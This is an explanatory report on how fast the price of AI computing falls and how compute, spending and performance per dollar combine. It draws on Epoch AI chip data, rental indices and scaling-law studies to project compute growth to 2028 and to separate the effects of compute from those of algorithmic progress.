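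A hedonic regression also needs many products. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Coyle and Nguyen had too few observations to run one when they studied Amazon's cloud prices in 2018, so they divided each price by a unit of performance instead. Epoch AI's 24 chips, with prices defined in two ways, would also make a weak sample.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) similarly measured the cost of standard computations on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to microprocessors. It changed the standard as computers changed, from addition speed to suites of complex programs. An ideal chained index would follow the price of every task that computers perform, weighted by its importance, but Nordhaus judged this far beyond the available data because almost nobody had recorded which tasks computers performed or what each was worth. For AI chips, the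 equivalent of changing the standard would be to replace peak ratings with measured training and inference tests as these become available.

Nordhaus found much faster price declines than the official statistics show, and cites recent estimates of 25% to 45% a year for computers. Epoch AI's interval for AI chips corresponds to a price decline of 26% to 40% a year, which is fast but not unusual in the history of computing.

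### Why the official price index is rising

By contrast, the US government's price index for business investment in computers and peripheral equipment rose 5.0% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026). The index's annual averages can be compared with Epoch AI's figures for chips.

| Year | Official computer price index | Price per unit of AI chip performance |
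|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +0.3% | −19% |
| 2025 | +1.6% | −48% |

The choice between them has a large effect. Spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data grew about 17-fold in current dollars between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Adjusting that spending with the official index would still give growth of about 17-fold, while the total TPP of the chips sold grew 40-fold.

The contrast is partly due to timing, because about two thirds of the official index's 5% rise came in the first quarter of 2026, after Epoch AI's series ends.

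Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the official category also includes ordinary office computers. This difference in coverage matters, but it cannot explain the whole gap. If AI hardware made up a quarter of the category in 2025 and its price fell by 48%, the price of everything else in the category would have had to rise by 18% to produce the official figure.

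Memory became much more expensive in 2026, which raised the cost of servers and office computers. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) put contract prices for two common types of memory at about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) reports record increases in US producer prices of 7.8% for computers in the year to February 2026 and 26% for semiconductors and other electronic components in the year to April.

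The remaining explanation is that official statistics probably miss part of the improvement in quality. The same index fell from 813,997 in 1959 to 100 in 2017, an average decline of 14% a year, but Byrne and colleagues suspected a problem with the more recent figures. According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, they were puzzled that official computer prices had barely fallen while the processors inside were improving so quickly.

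The official index and Epoch AI's measure can therefore both be accurate, because they measure different things. Buyers replacing the same office computers in early 2026 faced higher prices, while buyers moving from H100s to GB300s got more rated performance per dollar. The official index is a poor deflator for AI chip spending because it covers too many other products and may understate how much new chip generations improve.

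### What rental prices showed in 2026

Rental prices are another source of evidence, and they change faster than purchase prices. Tracking one chip's hourly rental price is a matched-model comparison, since the hardware stays the same.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly H100 price index that combines prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces. The index gives large clouds more weight, rejects implausible jumps and limits the effect of sources entering or leaving. The page also lists typical prices for one-year contracts.

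| Period | H100 composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

H100 rents fell steeply until 2025, far faster than the chip's purchase price. The typical price of a one-year contract then rose 38%, from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although many in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. A developer signing in March got 28% less H100 time per dollar than one who had signed in October.

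The composite index hardly moved over those five months. SemiAnalysis explains that providers change their posted prices only occasionally, often after contract prices have shifted. By early 2026 on-demand capacity was also sold out, so nobody could rent a chip at some of the posted prices. Quotes can go missing for many other reasons. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) tests how such gaps affect price benchmarks and notes that no cited source supplies the true prices of unobserved offers.

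Rents kept rising through the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports October figures from the data provider Ornn, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Since January, rents had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent.

The level of rents is harder to establish. In mid-October a transaction index put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A growth rate has to be calculated from the same index at both dates. Comparing SemiAnalysis' January composite of $2.82 with the $2.74 would show a 3% fall in rents, in a period when Ornn recorded a 35% rise.

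By Ornn's figures, the H200's rent almost doubled relative to the H100's in under ten months, which is also a reason to be cautious about using TPP to measure quality. TPP ignores the H200's better memory, so a deflator based on it would treat the two chips as the same product throughout that period.

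## Relating compute growth to spending growth

The amount of computing a buyer gets equals the money spent multiplied by the performance each dollar buys. The same holds for growth:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

The computing capacity a company buys is, by definition, its spending times performance per dollar, so the yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and performance per dollar has grown 49% a year. The capacity they buy should therefore grow 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5-fold a year, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips sold since 2024. The match is partly luck, since capital spending includes buildings, and the 49% figure includes 4-bit speed while the 2.5-fold estimate doesn't.

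Percentages cannot simply be added. Growth of 70% and 49% makes 153%, not 119%. With doubling times, it is the reciprocals that add up:

1 ÷ T(compute) = 1 ÷ T(spending) + 1 ÷ T(performance per dollar)

Spending that grows 70% a year doubles in 15.7 months, and performance per dollar that grows 49% a year doubles in 20.9 months. Together they double compute in nine months.

Spending growth and growth in compute per dollar must both be measured in nominal dollars or both in constant dollars. Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth in compute per dollar is in constant dollars, and the nominal rate is 45%. Multiplying nominal spending growth by the constant-dollar rate overstates compute growth by the rate of inflation, about 3% a year.

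### Extra factors for a single run

A training run uses part of a fleet for part of a year, so its compute depends on more than the fleet's price:

compute of a run = cost of the fleet × peak speed per dollar × share of the fleet used × duration × utilisation

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) give figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that show how these factors combine. The speed of the leading company-owned systems, rated in the fastest number format each supports down to 8 bits, grew 3.0-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The duration of the ten largest training runs grew 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2-fold a year, which matches the growth rate they cite for the compute used in the largest training runs from 2018 to 2024. Changes in the share of the system used and in utilisation therefore needed to contribute almost nothing to that growth.

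The amortised or rental cost of the run itself already includes the share and duration, so adjusting for them again would count them twice. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million in amortised hardware and energy and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 cost about $490 million and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cost rose 12-fold and compute 25-fold, so the number of operations per dollar doubled over the 28 months between the two releases, a gain of 36% a year.

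### All AI chips, from late 2024 to late 2025

Epoch AI's table of chip sales has the data needed to test the identity on a whole market. For each chip, it lists spending in 2025 dollars and TPP per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Multiplying the two and dividing by $26,000 gives the performance bought, expressed as the number of H100s with the same total TPP.

| Chip | Spending, Q4 2024 | TPP per dollar | TPP bought (million H100s) | Spending, Q4 2025 | TPP per dollar | TPP bought (million H100s) |
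|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | $19.62 billion | 0.90 | 0.68 | $0.61 billion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| H20 | $4.02 billion | 0.32 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| GB200 | $7.70 billion | 1.72 | 0.51 | $15.51 billion | 1.76 | 1.05 |
| GB300 | – | – | – | $32.03 billion | 2.33 | 2.87 |
| Trainium2 | $0.78 billion | 4.26 | 0.13 | $1.34 billion | 4.38 | 0.23 |
| TPU v6e | $0.73 billion | 5.72 | 0.16 | $1.63 billion | 5.88 | 0.37 |
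| Other | $5.68 billion | 1.75 | 0.38 | $9.00 billion | 2.42 | 0.84 |
| **All chips** | **$38.53 billion** | **1.29** | **1.91** | **$60.12 billion** | **2.32** | **5.38** |

TPP grew 2.82-fold, the product of a 1.56-fold increase in spending and a 1.81-fold increase in performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 43% of the growth and performance per dollar for 57%. If only the GB300's 8-bit speed is counted, capacity grew 2.3-fold and performance per dollar 1.5-fold, so spending contributed more.

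The choice of quarters also matters, because buyers were switching to Blackwell chips at the time.

| Periods compared | Spending | Performance per dollar | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 and Q3 2025 | 1.57× | 2.19× | 3.45× |
| Q4 2024 and Q4 2025 | 1.56× | 1.81× | 2.82× |
| All of 2024 and all of 2025 | 1.63× | 1.91× | 3.12× |

Spending growth hardly changes, while the gain per dollar ranges from 1.8-fold to 2.2-fold. All three gains are well above the 1.49-fold trend since 2023, which includes the quiet period before Blackwell. A forecast that treated any of them as a normal year's gain would be too high.

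### Three indices from NVIDIA's sales

The table's NVIDIA figures can also be converted into chip counts. Epoch AI lists the units sold for 2023 and 2024. For the last quarter of 2025, dividing spending by price gives about 23,000 H100s and H200s at $26,000 each, 417,000 GB200s at $37,200 each and 757,000 GB300s at $42,300 each. The GB300 price is implied by its TPP and its performance per dollar.

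| NVIDIA's sales | Q4 2023 | Q4 2024 | Q4 2025 | Growth to Q4 2024 | Growth to Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.47 million | 1.21 million | 1.20 million | 2.6× | 1.0× |
| Spending (2025 dollars) | $14.3 billion | $31.3 billion | $48.2 billion | 2.2× | 1.5× |
| 8-bit speed (H100e) | 0.45 million | 1.24 million | 2.99 million | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| TPP (in H100s) | 0.45 million | 1.24 million | 3.95 million | 2.8× | 3.2× |
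| Average price per chip | $30,700 | $25,900 | $40,200 | 0.8× | 1.5× |

In the fourth quarter of 2025, NVIDIA sold about as many chips as a year earlier, but for 1.5 times the money and with 2.4 times the performance in 8-bit arithmetic, or 3.2 times in TPP. The whole rise in spending came from a higher average price. The two performance figures differ only because TPP counts the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

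The ranking of the indices by growth can change from year to year. In 2024 the number of chips grew slightly faster than spending, because NVIDIA sold many cheap H20s and the assumed price of an H100 fell from $30,000 to $28,000. Performance per dollar rose 1.3-fold that year, compared with 2.1-fold by TPP in 2025. The 2024 relationship between chip counts and spending would therefore have been a poor guide to 2025.

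The end of H20 sales affects this comparison too, since H20s made up 27% of NVIDIA's chips in the last quarter of 2024. Excluding H20s, the number of chips grew by 36% in 2025, spending grew 1.8-fold, and TPP grew 3.3-fold. TPP per dollar therefore grew 1.9-fold, compared with 2.1-fold when H20s are included. Part of NVIDIA's apparent progress came from no longer selling H20s, which provided little TPP per dollar.

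These indices are interdependent because Epoch AI derives units from revenue and assumed prices. An error in a price therefore cancels out of spending but stays in the other two indices. For example, Epoch AI puts the price of a GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000. NVIDIA's TPP grew 3.4-fold in 2025 at the lower price and 2.9-fold at the higher price, while spending grew 1.5-fold in both cases.

A similar comparison for all designers between 2023 and 2024 would also mislead, because Epoch AI's estimates start in 2022 for NVIDIA, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for other designers. Some of the growth in the 2024 total would come from adding designers to the data rather than from new production.

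### What published growth rates imply per dollar

Dividing the annual growth factor for compute by the one for cost gives the implied gain in compute per dollar. Epoch AI publishes both factors for frontier training runs. Pilz and colleagues publish both for leading AI supercomputers, whose 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate both for all AI computing in the United States in *Measuring the AI Economy*.

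| Object | Period | Compute per year | Spending per year | Implied gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language-model runs (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 5× | 3.5× | 1.43× |
| Leading supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.32× |
| US AI compute (Korinek and McKelvey) | 2023 to 2025 | 3.1× | 2.4× | 1.29× |

The implied gains in compute per dollar are imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for growth in frontier compute is four- to sixfold, and that uncertainty alone would allow a gain per dollar of 1.1 to 1.7 times. For supercomputers, the intervals are 2.4 to 2.7 for growth in speed and 1.8 to 2.1 for growth in cost, so the gain could be between 1.1 and 1.5 times.

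The number of chips per supercomputer grew 1.6-fold a year while the cost per supercomputer grew 1.9-fold. The cost per chip therefore rose about 19% a year, which was slower than the growth in chip speed.

Pilz and colleagues also compare their 1.9-fold growth in hardware cost with the 2.4-fold growth in training costs that Cottier and colleagues found. They attribute the difference to longer runs and rising staff costs. Longer runs are enough to explain it, since 1.4-fold growth in run length would raise the 1.9-fold rate to 2.7-fold. Staff costs cannot explain any of it, because the 2.4-fold rate covers only hardware and energy.

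All three gains are below the 49% that Epoch AI reports for newly sold chips since 2023. A fleet or a training run includes chips bought in earlier years, so its average improves later than that of new sales. The 49% also reflects 4-bit speed and the switch to Blackwell.

### How Korinek and McKelvey estimate US compute and spending

No official statistic reports how much AI computing a country does. Korinek and McKelvey start from electricity, because for a given mix of chips, the amount of computing rises in proportion to the power used. Their method has four steps:

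1. Take projections of the electricity used by US AI data centres.
2. Divide it among chip types, using each type's share of known clusters and its maximum rated power. This gives the hours worked by each type.
3. Multiply the hours by each chip's rated speed to get total compute.
4. Multiply the same hours by each chip's hourly rental price to get spending.

| Year | Spending | Compute (H100e) | Spending per H100e-hour |
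|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $36.9 billion | 1.09 million | $3.87 |
| 2024 | $90.5 billion | 3.41 million | $3.03 |
| 2025 | $219.2 billion | 10.7 million | $2.34 |

The last column divides spending by compute and by the 8,760 hours in a year, assuming the compute figures describe capacity running all year. The resulting average price of a unit of compute falls by about 22% a year, but only because newer chips, which offer more speed per rental dollar, make up more of the total. As a simplification, Korinek and McKelvey hold each chip type's rental price constant, so an A100-hour costs the same in their model in 2025 as in 2023.

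The spending series weights each chip-hour by a fixed rental price, so it is closer to a quantity index than to a record of what companies paid. The H100e series weights each chip-hour by rated speed. The 1.29-fold gain measures how much faster rated speed rises than rental price from one generation to the next, and excludes any change in the rental price of a given chip.

Epoch AI reports that one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. If the rents of all chips fell by 25% between the two years, spending in 2024 would have grown 2.45 × 0.75 = 1.8-fold, instead of the 2.45-fold calculated at constant prices. Compute would still have grown 3.1-fold, because that figure is calculated from electricity, so compute per dollar would have grown 1.7-fold. In 2026, when rents rose, assuming constant prices would understate the growth in spending.

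Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract price they could find for each chip, since large customers usually rent on long contracts. If true prices were higher by the same proportion every year, the estimates would understate spending but still get its growth right. A more serious problem is that the electricity projections date from 2024, so the 2025 figures partly reflect what analysts expected.

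As a check, they made a second estimate from global chip sales, adding each quarter's chips to a running stock. They describe the two methods as largely independent and consistent after an adjustment for geography. The growth rates agree only partly, however. Spending rose 3.9-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025 by the sales method, compared with about 2.4-fold in both years by the electricity method. Some of the 2024 gap is probably because the sales data start late for several chip designers, and omitting older chips makes the initial stock too small and its growth too fast.

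### Why the agreement is weak evidence

The implied gains of 1.29, 1.32 and 1.43 do not independently confirm one another. All three estimates use Epoch AI's chip data, and three of the four people who wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers* worked at Epoch AI. Each estimate also depends heavily on NVIDIA's A100 and H100, so an error in those chips' ratings would affect all three.

Much of the data that differs between the studies also cancels out when compute growth is compared with spending growth. Korinek and McKelvey calculate compute and spending from the same electricity total, so doubling it would double both and leave the gain in compute per dollar unchanged. For frontier runs, Epoch AI often calculates compute and cost from the same chip-hours, which cancel out in the same way. For supercomputers without a published cost, Pilz and colleagues multiply the price of the chips by Cottier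 and colleagues' factors for servers and networks, and by 0.85 for large buyers' discounts. These factors are the same for every system, so they don't affect growth. The comparison therefore depends essentially on the speed and price of each chip generation.

The spending figures also treat inflation differently. Pilz and colleagues adjust costs to January 2025 dollars with a price index for data processing and hosting, while Korinek and McKelvey describe their figures as nominal.

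Korinek and McKelvey collected rental prices, while Pilz and colleagues used purchase prices and published system costs. This evidence is partly independent because renters and buyers are partly different customers. Prices in both markets suggest that speed per dollar rises by about 30% a year across chip generations, which supports the general size of the gain for NVIDIA's chips at rated speed. Whether the chips reach that speed in use remains untested, because none of the three estimates measures the computing done.

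### Using the identity to find a bad estimate

The identity is more useful when the two series come from different sources, as they do for OpenAI, because an implausible gain per dollar then points to an error. OpenAI's reported cloud bill grew 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres to estimate the company's capacity at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

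Spending covers a whole year, so it has to be compared with average capacity during the year. If capacity grew at a steady rate within each year, the average was about 214,000 H100e in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025, a 4.2-fold increase. Dividing this by the 2.4-fold growth in spending implies a 1.75-fold gain in compute per dollar, far above the others. OpenAI would have paid about $3.60 per H100e-hour in 2024 and $2.07 in 2025.

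The 2025 price is plausible, but the 2024 price of $3.60 is well above the low $2s that H100s rented for that year. OpenAI probably had more capacity in 2024 than the power figures imply, or its reported spending included more than chip rental. Rounding could also explain part of the gap, because OpenAI gave its power at the end of 2023 as 0.2 gigawatts, which could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. The 17-fold growth in its capacity over two years is therefore less certain than its capacity at the end of 2025.

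### How training runs can outgrow the supply of chips

Compute for frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the capacity of chips sold now grows 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can outgrow chip capacity for a time. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019, in a series that ends before Blackwell became the main generation. Longer training runs contributed another 1.4-fold a year. The remaining growth, 5 ÷ (2.3 × 1.4) = 1.55-fold a year, must have come from frontier runs using a larger share of the world's chips, better utilisation, or chips from other designers. Over five years, this remainder compounds to a factor of nine.

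Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 246 million H100-hours. The 6.7 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2024 could supply 59 billion H100-hours in a year, so the run used about 0.4% of a year's supply. Developers cannot devote nearly all of the world's supply to one model, but a single run's share has had plenty of room to rise.

The developers' own shares are much larger, because they also use chips for experiments and for serving customers. The following table compares Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running then if installation takes one quarter.

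| Developer | Capacity used (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| **Total** | **6.13 million** | | **38%** |

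If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five developers' share was 51%. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because much of their parent companies' capacity serves other purposes.

Leading developers can raise their share of computing capacity by outbidding other users, as Anthropic did when it rented a whole data centre from SpaceXAI. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if this continued, two companies with a combined 20% of the world's capacity would increase their share by a third each year, doubling it in about two and a half years and reaching 80% within five. By the same arithmetic, five developers that start with a combined 38% would hold all the world's capacity after 3.4 years.

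They would run into difficulty before that, because cloud companies have committed much of the remaining capacity to other customers under long contracts, and social networks, smaller developers and scientists would have to give up their chips. The other factors have limits too. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and runs longer than about nine months probably waste more than they gain.

The largest sites also have room for larger training runs. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned system consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training run needed. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. If that rate continues, and runs stop getting longer but their compute still grows fivefold a year, the tenfold margin would last about five and a half years. Spreading runs over several sites could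 extend it.

Once those margins are gone, training compute can grow no faster than the supply of chips, and its growth again equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year for leading developers to keep increasing their training compute fourfold a year. If performance per dollar grows 1.3- to 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7- to 3.1-fold. If AI capital spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $7–9 trillion by 2029. Because $1 trillion is already almost 1% of world output, Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

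Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips to the existing stock, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

### A projection to 2028

The same identity gives a simple projection of how much computing performance the world will buy in 2028, compared with 2025:

(spending growth × growth in performance per dollar)³

The table shows the TPP of chips sold in 2028 as a multiple of the 2025 figure, using three growth rates for spending and three for performance per dollar, chosen to cover a reasonable range. Spending could stay flat, keep growing 1.7-fold a year like the largest cloud companies' capital spending, or grow 2.4-fold a year, the rate Korinek and McKelvey found for the United States. Performance per dollar could grow 1.3-fold a year, which Epoch AI describes as the historical pace; 1.49-fold, the pace since 2023; or 1.66-fold, the top of the interval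 for the 1.49-fold estimate.

| Spending growth per year | 1.3× per dollar | 1.49× per dollar | 1.66× per dollar | Chip spending in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0× | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 | $0.2 trillion |
| 1.7× | 11 | 16 | 22 | $1.0 trillion |
| 2.4× | 30 | 46 | 63 | $2.7 trillion |

The last column, in 2025 dollars, starts from the $196 billion that buyers spent in 2025 on the chips in Epoch AI's data. That figure excludes servers, networks and buildings, which would roughly double the cost.

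Uncertainty about spending growth affects the result far more than uncertainty about performance per dollar, because future spending is harder to predict. With performance per dollar growing at its central rate, the range for spending growth gives results from 3.3 to 46, a 14-fold difference. With spending growing at its central rate, the range for performance per dollar gives results from 11 to 22, only a twofold difference. The formula treats the two inputs equally, so raising either yearly growth factor by 10% raises the result by a third. Even a much narrower range for spending growth, from 1.4- to 2.0-fold a year, would change the result almost threefold.

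Evidence is mixed on whether financing will limit the growth of spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year, requiring them to draw on reserves or outside funding. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers.

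The inputs can also affect each other. When demand rises faster than factories can expand, sellers raise prices and each dollar buys less, as renters found in 2026. Very fast growth in spending is therefore less likely to coincide with very fast growth in performance per dollar, which makes the 63 in the corner of the table less plausible than either input alone suggests. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

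In the central case, the world's total stock of computing performance would grow about 18-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would grow 125-fold over three years. The largest run would then need about seven times its present share of the world's capacity, though longer runs and better utilisation could reduce that share.

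## Relating compute and spending to model capability

If the world buys 16 times as much computing performance in 2028 as in 2025, we could not infer from that alone how much better AI models will become. Researchers adopted training compute as a stand-in for capability because it very reliably predicts a model's error in predicting text, but that error predicts useful skills much less reliably.

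### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Developers measure loss on text that they kept out of training. Some report perplexity, which is the same measurement on another scale.

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many models of different sizes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used version:

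L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If α and β were both 0.3, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens would take 100 times as much compute and halve the gap between the loss and E. Halving the gap again would take another 100-fold increase in compute.

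This regularity lets a developer train small models, fit the curve and predict the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. But the formula holds only for a given set of methods and data, and it doesn't predict which tasks a model will be able to do.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the losses of some of the company's models. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in written steps. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. The value of E is also unknown, and as loss approaches E, a small further fall may bring a large gain in ability.

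Losses from different companies are not comparable either, because developers measure them on different test data. OpenAI, for example, uses its own codebase. Anthropic's loss of about 0.24 for Claude Fable 5.2 therefore doesn't show that its model predicts text three times as well as OpenAI's.

### One score from many benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, measure abilities more directly. But each covers a narrow range of difficulty, so weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying formula:

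score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The researchers fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If one model was scored only on benchmark A and another only on benchmark B, they can still be compared through models scored on both.

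Epoch AI scales its capability index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so ratios of scores are not meaningful, but a ten-point gap should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

Individual scores are uncertain, especially for older models. Epoch AI scores GPT-4's first version at 125.8, with an interval from 115 to 133. A single score also doesn't show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Several Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images.

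Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth sped up by 90% around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The test for such breaks is not very reliable. When Ho and colleagues ran their version on artificial data with steady growth, it detected a nonexistent break 38% of the time on average. However, growth in a separate measure of task length also sped up in 2024, which supports this break.

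### Why capability plotted against compute is misleading

The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. Dividing the yearly gain of 14 points by 0.70 suggests that ten times as much compute adds 20 points. But training methods also improved over the same years, and the 20 points include the effect of those improvements.

Suppose that tenfold compute adds *k* points, that better methods add *h* points a year, and that compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year. Capability then rises by *k* × *g* + *h* points a year, and a plot of capability against compute has the slope

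k + h ÷ g

Many combinations of *k* and *h* fit such a plot equally well. For example, a tenfold increase in compute could be worth 20 points with no progress in methods, or 10 points with better methods adding another 7 points a year. Plotting more models would not separate the two effects if compute and methods kept improving together. Plotting capability against spending adds a third influence, the falling price of compute. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so the same gain of 14 points a year would appear as 26 points for every tenfold increase in cost.

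The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* is an example of this confusion. It uses task lengths from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. These lengths rose 4.9-fold for every tenfold increase in training compute when plotted against Epoch AI's compute estimates.

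The writer included "kind of" in the title as a caveat. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks, so better methods must account for part of the slope. Using only four GPT models reduced the factor from 4.9 to 3.2.

If compute grows fivefold a year, the 4.9-fold relationship means task length doubles every 7.4 months. METR found a doubling time of about seven months by plotting task length against release date. The compute plot therefore largely shows the same trend as the plot over time, and release date predicted task length better than compute did.

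The distinction matters most in forecasts. By extending its line, the post estimates that a model would need about 10^35 FLOP of training compute to complete a task that takes a person 100 years. This estimate assumes that each tenfold increase in compute will come with the same improvement in methods as before. If compute growth slowed while methods kept improving at their current pace, such a model would need far less compute.

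### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the losses of about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They replaced N and D in the scaling law with "effective" quantities that grow over time even if the model and dataset stay the same size:

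- effective parameters = N × e^(a × years since the base year)
- effective data = D × e^(b × years since the base year)

Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so *a* and *b* together give the growth in effective compute that comes from better methods. These methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, which is 2.7-fold growth a year, usually rounded to threefold. The 95% interval for the doubling time is roughly 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold growth a year. Growth in physical compute contributed more to progress over the period. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and written reasoning.

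The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues used benchmark capability instead of loss and separated compute from methods in two steps:

1. **Compare models built in the same way.** Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with similar methods and data, so differences in capability within a generation mostly reflect compute. On average, tenfold compute added the equivalent of 9.2 ECI points.
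2. **Subtract the effect of compute from the overall trend.** Among the most capable models, the remainder rose by the equivalent of 7.1 points a year.

Without better methods, a developer would need about six times as much compute (10^(7.1 ÷ 9.2)) to gain 7.1 points. The central estimate is therefore that efficiency grows sixfold each year, though this depends heavily on which Llama generation is used for the first step.

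| Llama generation | ECI points from tenfold compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 10 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 11 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 20× | 7–50× |

If compute accounts for fewer points, methods must explain more of the trend. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The first step is also sensitive to revisions of the index. In Epoch AI's published scores, the largest Llama 2 model, which used about ten times as much compute as the smallest, scores 19 points higher. The table implies a gap of only 11 points. The interval for the smallest model's score runs from 68 to 103, so a slope based on that score is uncertain.

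Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. A comment on its LessWrong version objects that the result is driven by Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

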